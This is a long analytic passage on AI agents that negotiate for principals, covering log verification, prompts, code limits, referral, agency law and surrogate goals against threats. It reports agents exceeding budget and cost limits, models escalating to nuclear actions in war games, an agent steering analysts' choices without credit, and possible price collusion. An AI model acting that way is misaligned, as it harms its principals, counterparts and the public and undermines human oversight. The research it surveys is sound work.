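Arms control has dealt with a similar problem for missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that such agreements work because independent experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. They see no equivalent for AI, because research on the inner workings of neural networks isn't yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

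Bargaining makes verification harder still. The neutron detector revealed a narrow fact about a missile, but a state that handed over its agent and prompt would let its rival rehearse the negotiation until it found the lowest offer the agent would accept. Even then, the rival couldn't be sure that the copy it had tested was the one in use, because the state could replace the software or edit the prompt in seconds.

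One reply is that human envoys are no easier to inspect. An envoy may misremember a conversation or leave things out of a report, and nobody can search the envoy's memory afterwards. Software can record every message, instruction and private note with the exact time. Researchers can also repeat a negotiation between agents under changed conditions, as Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) did dozens of times with a book exchange. A human envoy can't repeat a negotiation without knowing how it went the first time.

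Principals can read the agents' records and rerun the agents, which is especially useful after something has gone wrong. However, a rerun may not reproduce the original choices, and the records are less useful during a crisis, when an official may have only minutes to read them.

A rival state has to rely on records that the other state keeps. If an agent escalates by accident and its government offers the log as proof, the rival would reasonably suspect that someone had edited it. The two states could reduce that suspicion by exchanging digital fingerprints of their logs every hour. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It would reveal nothing about the log's contents, but the rival could use it later to check that the log was the original. It couldn't prove that the log was accurate when the software wrote it.

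## What principals can control

To prevent a bad deal or a threat, a principal has to act before the talks begin or be ready to step in during them. Reading the log afterward can show what went wrong, but it can't undo either one. The principal can write better instructions, pay for a stronger model, put limits in code that the agent can't override, or make the agent ask before it commits. If these measures fail, the law determines who bears the loss.

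### Telling the agent what to want

In Project Swap, Anthropic's book exchange of September 2026, 201 employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, according to Clubic, but ruthless instructions raised the score by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12.

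If the score rises evenly over a list of ten books, each place on the list is worth about 0.11. On that assumption, the stronger model got its principal a book about one place higher, while ruthless instructions raised the book by one place for fewer than one person in five.

However, the score came from Claude's ranking of the books, and Claude knew its principals' tastes only from a five-minute chat. When Anthropic asked the participants to rank ten books themselves, the agent put 61% of the pairs in the same order as its principal, compared with 50% expected by chance. This implies a correlation of only about a third between the two rankings, although Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. A gain of 0.12 by Claude's ranking might therefore correspond to about 0.04 by the principal's own.

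Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall more to the agents' lack of information about their participants than to bad trading. A principal with ten minutes to write instructions would therefore probably do better to explain what it wants than to tell the agent to be tough. A grower could say that it would take $20 less from a buyer who also accepts misshapen fruit, or that delivery on Tuesday is worth $15 more to it than delivery on Thursday.

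Warm and dominant instructions led to different results in the MIT competition, which seems to contradict this. But its contestants wrote whole strategies, and their agents bargained over prices and contracts, where being tough could win better terms or end the talks. A swap of one book for another has no price to bargain over. Project Deal did have prices, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that instructions barely mattered there either. Aggressive sellers got more only because they opened higher. A principal can set the opening price directly, which may be more useful than telling the agent to be aggressive.

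### Asking for de-escalation

Instructions made much more difference in a simulated crisis. Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation game, with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, playing every nation. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tried three short additions to the prompt and, separately, a lower temperature, running each version ten times.

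| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Added summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Private notes on balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Private notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Original prompt, temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

The summary gave sensible advice, such as a warning that adversaries might misread a nation's actions, but it had very little effect. The two prompts that worked better made the model write up to 250 words about its strategy before choosing an action. This fits Fish and colleagues' finding that pricing agents changed their prices when the researchers rewrote the agents' notes.

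With the de-escalation prompt, nobody used nuclear weapons. This was a small change, because the original version had produced only about six nuclear actions among some 2,500. The nations still grew more aggressive over the two weeks, but their average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 in the original version.

Lowering the temperature presumably helped because violent actions were among the model's less likely choices, and a low temperature makes unlikely choices rarer. It would not help with a model whose most likely choice is an attack, such as GPT-5.2 in Touchent's game.

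Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard case, expecting it to escalate more readily than better-trained models, but they acknowledge that the result needs repeating on other models. All eight nations in each run also played under the same prompt, so none of them faced an opponent that was trying to exploit its restraint. The game also doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its objectives.

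An opponent could exploit restraint. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by seizing a port and lose 100 if the other state retaliated. A 16% chance of retaliation deters the rival, because the expected loss of 16 exceeds the gain. If the de-escalation prompt reduced that chance by 57%, the same percentage by which it reduced the escalation score, the chance would be about 7% and the rival would seize the port. GPT-5.2 had this problem in Payne's open-ended games, which it lost to opponents that had learned to expect restraint.

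Newer models respond to the wording of a crisis prompt, but not always as intended. In Adl and Williams's Greenland game, the rate of escalation was almost exactly the same under a prompt that stressed international law as under the neutral prompt. The legal prompt may have had so little effect because it described the dispute differently but didn't ask for a plan to calm it down. A better test of Elbaum and Panter's method would be to give the de-escalation prompt to one side only and tell the other to take advantage of any weakness.

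### Paying for a stronger model

For ordinary trade, Anthropic's experiments suggest that the choice of model matters more than the tone of the instructions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, estimated the cost of using a weaker model by having nine models haggle over electronic devices, vehicles and property, each as both buyer and seller. Against a DeepSeek-R1 buyer, sellers using one of three weaker models took in 7–14% less than sellers using DeepSeek-R1. Buyers using those weaker models against a DeepSeek-R1 seller paid only 1–2% more than buyers using DeepSeek-R1. The comparison covers 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, so it excludes losses from a weak agent's failure to reach one.

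The counterpart can also buy a better model. In Project Deal, having Opus instead of Haiku was worth $2.68 to a seller and $2.45 to a buyer. If those effects add up, the price changes by only 23 cents when both principals switch to Opus. But if only one switches, the other gets a worse price, so both may end up paying for upgrades that mostly cancel out. Stronger agents can increase the combined gain when there are several issues to trade, but not when the only issue is price.

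Some principals can't afford a better agent. Clubic reports that OpenAI limits its "dots", personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, to subscribers on two of ChatGPT's paid plans. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the analysis of the MIT competition, sees such agents as an opportunity for people who never had the time or money to hire a negotiator. She also warns that they could widen inequalities if the best ones go first to people who are already well off.

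### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

A model that bargains well may still break its principal's limits. Zhu and colleagues told buyers never to exceed their budget and sellers never to go below the wholesale cost, and told both to reject any deal that broke these limits.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
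| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator of the nine models, but it overspent more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. The average rates understate overspending on smaller budgets, because no model overspent with the two largest of the five budgets, which at least covered the retail price. If the averages weight all five budgets equally, the overspending rate across the other three was roughly 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5% for o4-mini.

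These models all date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. None of the flagship models in Liang and Xu's supply game signed a contract that lost money. But the open-weight agents that Liu tested in 2026 still broke their principals' instructions in almost half of their agreements.

A generous limit can cost money even if the agent respects it. Zhu and colleagues' buyers got discounts nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of that gap is automatic, since a buyer that can't pay the retail price must get a discount or go without. But agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first affordable offer, and some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. A principal could give its agent a limit lower than the real one, but some weaker buyers with low budgets kept haggling over impossible deals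 until they reached the 30-round cap.

Ordinary code can enforce a price limit much more reliably than a prompt. If the supermarket's ceiling is $1,000 and its agent tries to accept $1,020, a program that checks every acceptance can block the message. This check prevents overspending even if the model misreads its instructions or is tricked.

An arbiter goes further by having a separate program set the price instead of the language model. The agents may still discuss quality and delivery, but each principal enters its limit in the program, which checks whether the limits overlap and, if they do, sets the price halfway between them. With a floor of $910 and a ceiling of $1,000, the price is $955. Neither agent can change the price by being persuasive, so a principal with a cheap model gets the same price as one with an expensive model. The example comes from a vendor's demonstration, which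 shows that the design can run but doesn't test how principals would use it.

Principals would have a reason to enter false limits. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out in 1983 how far they should go. Suppose each side's true limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $900 and $1,000, and neither side knows the other's. In the simplest equilibrium, a grower with a floor of f and a supermarket with a ceiling of c enter

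grower: 925 + (2/3)(f − 900)
supermarket: 908.33 + (2/3)(c − 900).

A grower whose floor is $910 therefore enters about $932, and a supermarket whose ceiling is $1,000 enters $975. The price is about $953, so the two exaggerations almost cancel out. But if the supermarket's ceiling is $930, it enters about $928, which is below the grower's $932. The program then reports that no deal is possible, although a sale would have gained the two sides $20 in total. On average they get about 84% of the gain that honest entries would produce, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure can do better in this case without outside money.

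The arbiter doesn't stop threats either. Before anyone enters a number, the supermarket can still threaten to drop the grower's lettuce. If the grower gives in and enters $890 instead of $910, the price falls by $10.

Code can also restrict what the agents send each other. A filter might miss a veiled threat, but a principal could allow its agent to exchange nothing except numbers. In Liang and Xu's experiment, that reduced the rate of agreement only slightly. It would prevent an agent from threatening in words or explaining its principal's limits, and would shut out any instructions hidden in the counterpart's messages. The price would be losing the conversations in which two sides discover that one of them needs early delivery and the other doesn't mind. (A surrogate goal leaves the threat in place but tries to make it less harmful.)

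### When the agent should ask

Referral, in which the agent hands a decision back to its principal, covers cases that no fixed limit anticipates. It costs the principal time, so the agent has to weigh that against the cost of a mistake. If the agent has a probability p of being right and a mistake costs w, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)w. If asking costs r, the agent should ask whenever

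p < 1 − r/w.

Suppose accepting a bad offer would cost the grower $40 and answering a question takes $5 worth of its time. The agent should ask unless it is at least 87.5% sure the offer is good. But if the strawberries also lose $20 of their value while the agent waits, the cost of asking, r, rises to $25 and the threshold falls to 37.5%. The agent should then accept some offers that are probably bad, because asking costs more than half as much as a mistake.

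DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether models make this choice sensibly. ("Escalate" here means passing a decision up to a human.) They gave eight models questions with answers on record, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or a hotel guest had cancelled. The model saw a hint and its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a high credit score got their loans. It made a prediction, then decided whether to act on it or refer it to a human. The table shows the accuracy at which each model would refer half its decisions.

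| Model | Accuracy at which it refers half its decisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would refer most of its decisions even if the hint indicated perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini come from the same company, but one would refer most of the decisions that the other would make alone. Without a hint, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

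Telling a model how much worse a mistake is than a referral helped most when the model also reasoned more. In one setting, a mistake was four times as bad as a referral, so a model should have referred the decision unless it was at least 75% likely to be right. GPT-5-mini made the better choice 64.7% of the time, which rose to 87.1% when the prompt included this ratio and the model reasoned more. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 62.0% to 78.8% with both changes, but hardly at all with either one alone. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation, it made almost no errors, even on film recommendations, which the training had left out.

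None of these tasks was a negotiation. Without the hint, the trained model's rate of correct choices also fell to about 84%. In the strawberry sale, nobody tells the agent that 91% of offers like this one are worth accepting. A large buyer could estimate that figure from past deals that its managers approved or rejected, but a small grower would have too few past deals to do this.

### What referral costs

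Referrals also take up the principal's limited attention. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. If a firm's agents hold 1,000 negotiations a day and refer a tenth of them, and each referral takes ten minutes to answer, the firm needs nearly 17 hours of staff time a day, or about two people working full time.

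An agent that can refer decisions to its principal is also less able to commit to a limit, since the counterpart can hold out until the agent asks for a higher one. Suppose the supermarket values the pallet at $1,000 and its agent may pay at most $920. The grower's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be $900 or $940. If nobody at the supermarket will answer questions, a $900 grower accepts $920 and a $940 grower leaves. The supermarket gains $80 half the time, or $40 on average.

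If the agent can ask the manager, both kinds of grower hold out and the two sides split the bargaining range at $950 or $970. The supermarket gains $50 or $30, which again averages $40, before paying for the manager's time. Staying out of reach is therefore better whenever the grower is more likely than not to have the low reservation value. Referral is better when high reservation values are common enough to make up for the manager's time and the weaker bargaining position.

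A referral also doesn't guarantee that the person who answers makes an independent decision. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to advise an imaginary farming cooperative. They made four choices between two reasonable options, such as whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of cost. The agent argued for an option picked by a hidden coin toss, and the researchers forbade it to mislead anyone. The analysts chose the option it favored in 86% of cases.

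The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. Even when the agent disagreed with a view an analyst had already stated, the analyst switched 60% of the time. Most of them later repeated the agent's arguments in their explanations, but only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from.

The researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences, so an ordinary agent might have less influence. Both options were also defensible, which made it easy to go along with a suggestion. A manager who knows the strawberry market may resist more firmly when real money is at stake. Still, a manager who wants an independent check could ask the agent for the offer and the facts without a recommendation.

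### Human control of nuclear decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use, which amounts to a referral rule for one decision. Even if a state keeps its pledge, the referral may come too late to help much. Suppose an agent has publicly threatened a nuclear strike unless the other side withdraws by noon, and the other side hasn't moved. The leader can carry out the threat or expose it as a bluff. If the agent had needed approval for the ultimatum, the leader could have chosen a milder one.

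In Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys of the public, automation made nuclear threats more credible. A state that pledges human control also gives up that extra credibility, but this matters only if it wants to make such threats. When a firm's agent fails to refer a decision to a human, the result is usually a bad contract, so the firm can reasonably choose speed. A state has far more reason to accept the delay of human review.

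### Signed mandates and agency law

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit, the company wants to understand how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome, and is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users' interests conflict. It is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how far it should trust other agents. An agent needs enough trust to take real threats seriously, but not so much that it gives in to bluffs. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

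Such norms could both help and restrict principals. If Anthropic decides that Claude should avoid very lopsided deals, a grower in a strong bargaining position can't be sure its agent will take full advantage of it. The developer would then have some control over the bargain without being a party to it.

Principals could also give their agents a signed mandate, a document that states the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares it to a power of attorney. A digital signature can show who signed the mandate and that nobody has altered it since, so a buyer's agent could check a seller's agent's claim that it isn't authorised to go below $960. But the signature can't show that the agent obeys the mandate or that $960 is the seller's true limit. The seller can also sign a new mandate a minute later, so the document would be a strong commitment only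 if replacing it were slow or expensive.

The law already has rules for people who negotiate on behalf of others. Under the French Civil Code, as Clubic explains, a principal can authorize another person to act in its name, but only within the mandate. An AI agent isn't a person, so the rule doesn't apply to it directly.

The counterpart usually can't see the agent's mandate, and the law often protects the counterpart when the agent exceeds it. Suppose the grower's agent sells the strawberries to the supermarket for $880 after the grower privately told it not to go below $900. If the agent were human and the grower had given the supermarket good reason to think the agent could agree to that price, English and American courts would generally hold the grower to the sale under the doctrine of apparent authority. If the supermarket knew about the limit, the sale wouldn't normally bind the grower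 unless the grower later accepted it.

A human agent who exceeds an agreed limit may have to pay for the damage. Software has no money, so the loss falls on its principal, the counterpart or the developer. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The case didn't involve a negotiated contract, but a firm would be unwise to assume that it can disown its agent's deals.

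A principal with a signed mandate therefore faces a tradeoff. Showing the supermarket a floor of $900 would protect the grower from a sale at $880, but it would also reveal the lowest price the grower would take. The grower could instead disclose a different limit, such as a requirement that it confirm any sale before the sale becomes binding. That would protect it legally without revealing its floor, but referral brings delays and weaker commitment.

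Human representatives also have duties to their clients that don't depend on the wording of a mandate. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers point to American stockbrokers, who must look for the best available price, and to the licensing exams that brokers and advisers must pass. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Project Swap shows why testing that understanding would be useful, since an agent could trade very well and still end up with a book that its principal didn't want.

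An agent can also serve its principal faithfully while harming everyone else. According to Clubic, in July 2026 France's competition authority relayed several firms' concerns that agents negotiating prices with each other might collude. The authority also asked for open standards for trade between agents, so that no dominant company could set the rules alone.

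## Making carried-out threats less harmful with surrogate goals

Limits and referrals govern what a principal's own agent does, but they can't stop someone else from threatening it. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017), Tobias Baumann suggested accepting that threats will come and changing what gets destroyed when someone carries one out. The Center, a research group in London, has since employed or funded the people behind much of the research on the idea.

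Suppose Alice wants Bob's stall in a local market, which is worth $40 to him. She threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless his AI agent gives up the stall. The advertisements would cost Bob $60. The agent gives up the stall half the time, and Alice runs the advertisements whenever it refuses. Bob's expected loss is 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $60 = $50.

Bob could instead tell his agent to consider it equally bad if Alice burns $100 of her own money or spends it on the advertisements. If she threatens to burn the money, the agent again gives in half the time. When it refuses, she burns it and Bob loses nothing, so his expected loss falls to 0.5 × 40 = $20. If the stall is worth $150 to Alice, she expects to gain 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = $25 from either threat.

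Preventing the burning is a surrogate goal, an added goal that redirects threats toward something Bob doesn't care about. It doesn't protect the stall, which Bob still loses half the time.

### Getting Alice to switch

The two threats have to cost Alice the same. If she owns the local newspaper, the advertisements might cost her only $30, and she would have no reason to burn $100 instead. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists such private information as a key obstacle, because each side rarely knows exactly how the threats compare for the other.

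Alice also has to believe that Bob's agent cares about the burning. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it ignores such threats. Threatening to burn $100 then gains her 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 100 = $12.50 on average, so she sticks with the advertisements. Bob could compensate by having his agent treat burning a smaller amount as equally bad. If the agent minds burning $77 as much as $100 of advertisements, Alice does about equally well with either threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes this kind of compensation in its research agenda.

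Even if Alice has no doubts, equal treatment leaves her indifferent between the two threats. To make her prefer threatening to burn, Bob can make the burning slightly cheaper for her, or make his agent slightly less likely to give in to advertisements. But if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal and threatens advertisements anyway, the second option may cause Bob's agent to handle that threat worse than before, according to Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*.

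She might also threaten to do both. The Center on Long-Term Risk's original proposal recommends choosing a surrogate goal unrelated to the principal's real goals, so that a single act can't harm both. But it acknowledges that someone who wants to make the biggest possible threat may still target both.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Some changes achieve this only on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, define a stricter kind for principals who delegate. Let G be the game the principals face and Π(G) the outcome when their agents play it. The principals can tell their agents to play a different game, G′, with fewer actions or different payoffs. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

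uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every principal i, with certainty,

where uᵢ measures what principal i really wants, whatever payoffs it gave its agent. The principals don't have to estimate how likely each outcome is. This matters because they may have delegated precisely because they couldn't work out how the game would go.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is a desert between two states, A and B, where geologists have found oil. Each state appoints a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to bring an army. If only one state brings an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so by default both bring one. In the modified game, both states tell their representatives to leave the army at home but to treat conflicting demands as if they were a war.

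| Choices | Payoffs to A and B with armies | Payoffs the representatives are told to use without armies | What the states really get without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| A demands, B refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A refrains, B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives see the same numbers in both games, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, each state now gets 1 instead of −3, and nothing else changes. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each state's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Neither state is worse off, however often the representatives demand the desert.

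This argument assumes that representatives never choose an action if another is better whatever the opponent does, and that removing such inferior actions wouldn't affect their play. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if only the labels differ. Labels sometimes matter to people, but Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects the choice belongs in the description of the game. The assumption looks doubtful for language models, since translating Touchent's prompt into Japanese changed what Claude did.

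### Agents that read each other's instructions

A state that left its army at home while the other armed would get −5, so each state's instruction has to depend on the other's. Program games allow this by having each principal submit a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. For example, the two growers, who each earn 3 if both keep their prices up and 1 if both cut them, could both submit a program that keeps the price up if the other program is identical and cuts it otherwise. If one grower submitted anything else, the other's program would cut its price, and the first grower would earn at most 1.

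Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can be an equilibrium of such a game, provided that each principal gets at least as much by default as it would if the other side tried only to hurt it.

But two sides can still fail to reach an equilibrium if they have different expectations. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) therefore studies players who maximise their expected payoff given their own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about the other's program. In one example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

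A renegotiation program keeps its original demand but adds a second step. If the demands clash and the other program also renegotiates, each names an outcome better for both, such as the third slot, and they adopt it if they name the same one. Otherwise they stick to their demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by adding this step, provided the player is certain that the other side won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

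The players might name different outcomes, which would only move the bargaining problem to the second step. In a more elaborate version, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and a fixed rule picks one that both accept. Each set can depend on the other player's program. Under a further assumption about punishment, players have no reason to avoid programs that together guarantee each player a minimum payoff. This minimum is the player's lowest payoff among all efficient outcomes, meaning those where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the meeting example, the minimum is 1.

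In the strawberry sale, every price from $900 to $1,000 is efficient, and at $900 the grower gains nothing, so the theorem guarantees the grower no more than a failed deal would. It does protect against destruction, because if the supermarket carried out its lettuce boycott, the guarantee would bring both sides back to 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues describe the setting as idealised, because the players must be able to read each other's code exactly. A language model's prompt doesn't meet this requirement, since someone can read all of it and still not know what the model will do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda also says that the more elaborate algorithm needs reworking, because it offers the minimum unconditionally and so gives the other side a reason to bargain harder. The center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that readable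 code may also make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more attractive.

### Teaching language models to mind burning money

A surrogate goal works as intended only if Bob's agent responds to a burning threat just as it would have responded to the original one. In April 2026 Oesterheld and colleagues published what is, as far as they know, the first experiment on this. They used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, which were already old by the time of publication.

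GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would cost the restaurant. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as a vow to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model decides whether the target should give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers to each version.

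In early trials, some models never gave in, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore told the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to harmless ones, and gave examples of each. The rates of giving in varied between scenarios. Because they partly reflect these instructions, they are a poor guide to how a commercial agent would respond to a threat.

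Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and tell the model to treat the burning as equally bad. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, which they tried only on GPT-3.5. In two of the main variants, they trained it to answer burning threats with responses originally written for ordinary threats. Training on GPT-3.5's own responses worked better than training on GPT-4's.

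The third method uses three separate requests to the model. In the first, the model detects a threat to burn money. In the second, it rewrites the threat as the ordinary threat it stands for. In the last, it responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original, because it might be less willing to give in if it knew that nobody would be harmed. The fourth method is the same, except that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 does the rewriting.

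The researchers measured success by averaging (q − p)² across the scenarios, where p is the probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before any change and q is the probability of giving in to the burning threat afterwards. Errors in either direction cause problems. If Bob's agent gave in to burning only 30% of the time, Alice would expect to lose $25 by threatening it and would go back to advertisements. If it gave in 70% of the time, Bob would lose $28 instead of $20, and Alice's expected gain would triple to $75.

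With only 20 answers per version, p and q will look different by chance, so the researchers subtracted from the squared difference the amount that chance would add on average. If a model gave in to 10 of 20 ordinary threats and 12 of 20 burning threats, the raw squared difference would be 0.01 and the correction about 0.026. The estimate would then be −0.016. A true squared difference can't be negative, but such errors tend to cancel out over many scenarios.

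| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat | Effect on tests of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | Large drop for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | Little or none |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model | Little or none |

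Fine-tuning the rewriting step also worked better than the simple prompt. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of 101 scenarios.

The third column comes from 1,216 other scenarios, in which banknotes might burn in an accident or a work of performance art. An agent that spent Bob's money to stop the performance would be applying the surrogate goal too broadly. The three-step method did best here because it intervenes only when it detects the right kind of threat. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the prompt altered them. With the prompt, Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, did much worse on the ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall.

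This is fairly good evidence that even old models can behave as the proposal requires. But nobody played Alice, so the experiment doesn't show whether a threatener would switch to burning money. The agent could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The surrogate goal was also very narrow, covering only literal banknotes. The researchers' list of pointless threats included sending money to an abandoned account, which is about as close as a software agent could get to burning it.

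### Proving that the agent cares

Once Alice has switched to burning money, Bob would do better if his agent ignored her. His expected loss would fall from $20 to nothing, and she would burn $100 for no gain. So she has good reason to doubt any surrogate goal she can't check, just as she would doubt any hidden mandate. With the three-step method, Bob could show her the code for the first two steps without revealing how often his agent gives in at the third, but he could change the code afterwards.

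*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) covers promises that the other side can check by watching what happens, such as disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. In the desert example, each state could see whether the other had sent an army. A surrogate goal is harder to check this way, because one refusal is consistent with an agent that gives in half the time. Five refusals in a row would be suspicious, since an honest agent would produce them only about 3% of the time, but by then Alice would have burned $500.

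The Center on Long-Term Risk treats verification as an open question. It suggests that a counterpart might only need to confirm that the principal had changed the agent's goal and handed all decisions to the agent.

### More threats and harder bargaining

If the costs match exactly, a surrogate goal gives Alice no new reason to threaten Bob. But the costs have to include legal risks as well as money. Suppose the advertisements would also carry a 20% chance that she has to pay $500 for libel. Running them would then cost her $200 on average, and she would expect to lose $25 by making the threat, so she wouldn't make it. If Bob's agent treats burning $100 as equally bad, she can expect to gain $25 by threatening to do that instead, with no legal risk. Bob then loses $20 on average, whereas without the surrogate goal he would lose nothing.

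A surrogate goal could also tempt Bob to bargain harder, because refusing a threat no longer hurts him. If he told his agent to give in only 20% of the time, Alice would lose by threatening to burn money and might return to the advertisements. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. It expects counterparts to participate only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands, and it offers two possible definitions of that condition.

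An agent satisfies participation independence if it demands what it would have demanded had the counterpart refused to take part. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it demands what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the counterpart would refuse. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a disputed resource whether or not the counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had not expected protection from conflict. It meets the first condition but not the second. The second condition would favour adopting a surrogate goal before deciding on any demands, so that whoever sets them still has something to lose.

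### When only one side takes part

Bob can adopt a surrogate goal without any promise from Alice. If she ignores it and his agent treats advertisements as before, he is no worse off.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe another case in which one principal's instruction is enough. Two robots share a resource and bargain over which project to work on. The first has an incentive to steal the resource, so the second guards it, which slows both down. The first robot's owner forbids it to steal and adjusts its payoffs so that it still bargains over projects as before. The second robot no longer needs to guard the resource, and both owners gain in every case. One objection is that an owner who alone can make binding commitments could insist on its favourite project instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other owner may be committed to resisting such a demand, but would have little reason to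 resist a change that helps both.

When both sides have to take part, they may want different improvements. State A, for example, would prefer a version of the desert game in which it gets the desert peacefully whenever both demand it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a state could accept whichever improvement the other proposes, as long as no further safe improvement is possible, because even the less favourable version avoids war.

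### A harmless substitute for war

Burning banknotes would be an odd threat between states, because a government would struggle to explain to voters why it gave up territory to stop a rival from burning its own money. A nuclear attack might also bring retaliation, and few harmless acts would carry a comparable risk for the attacker.

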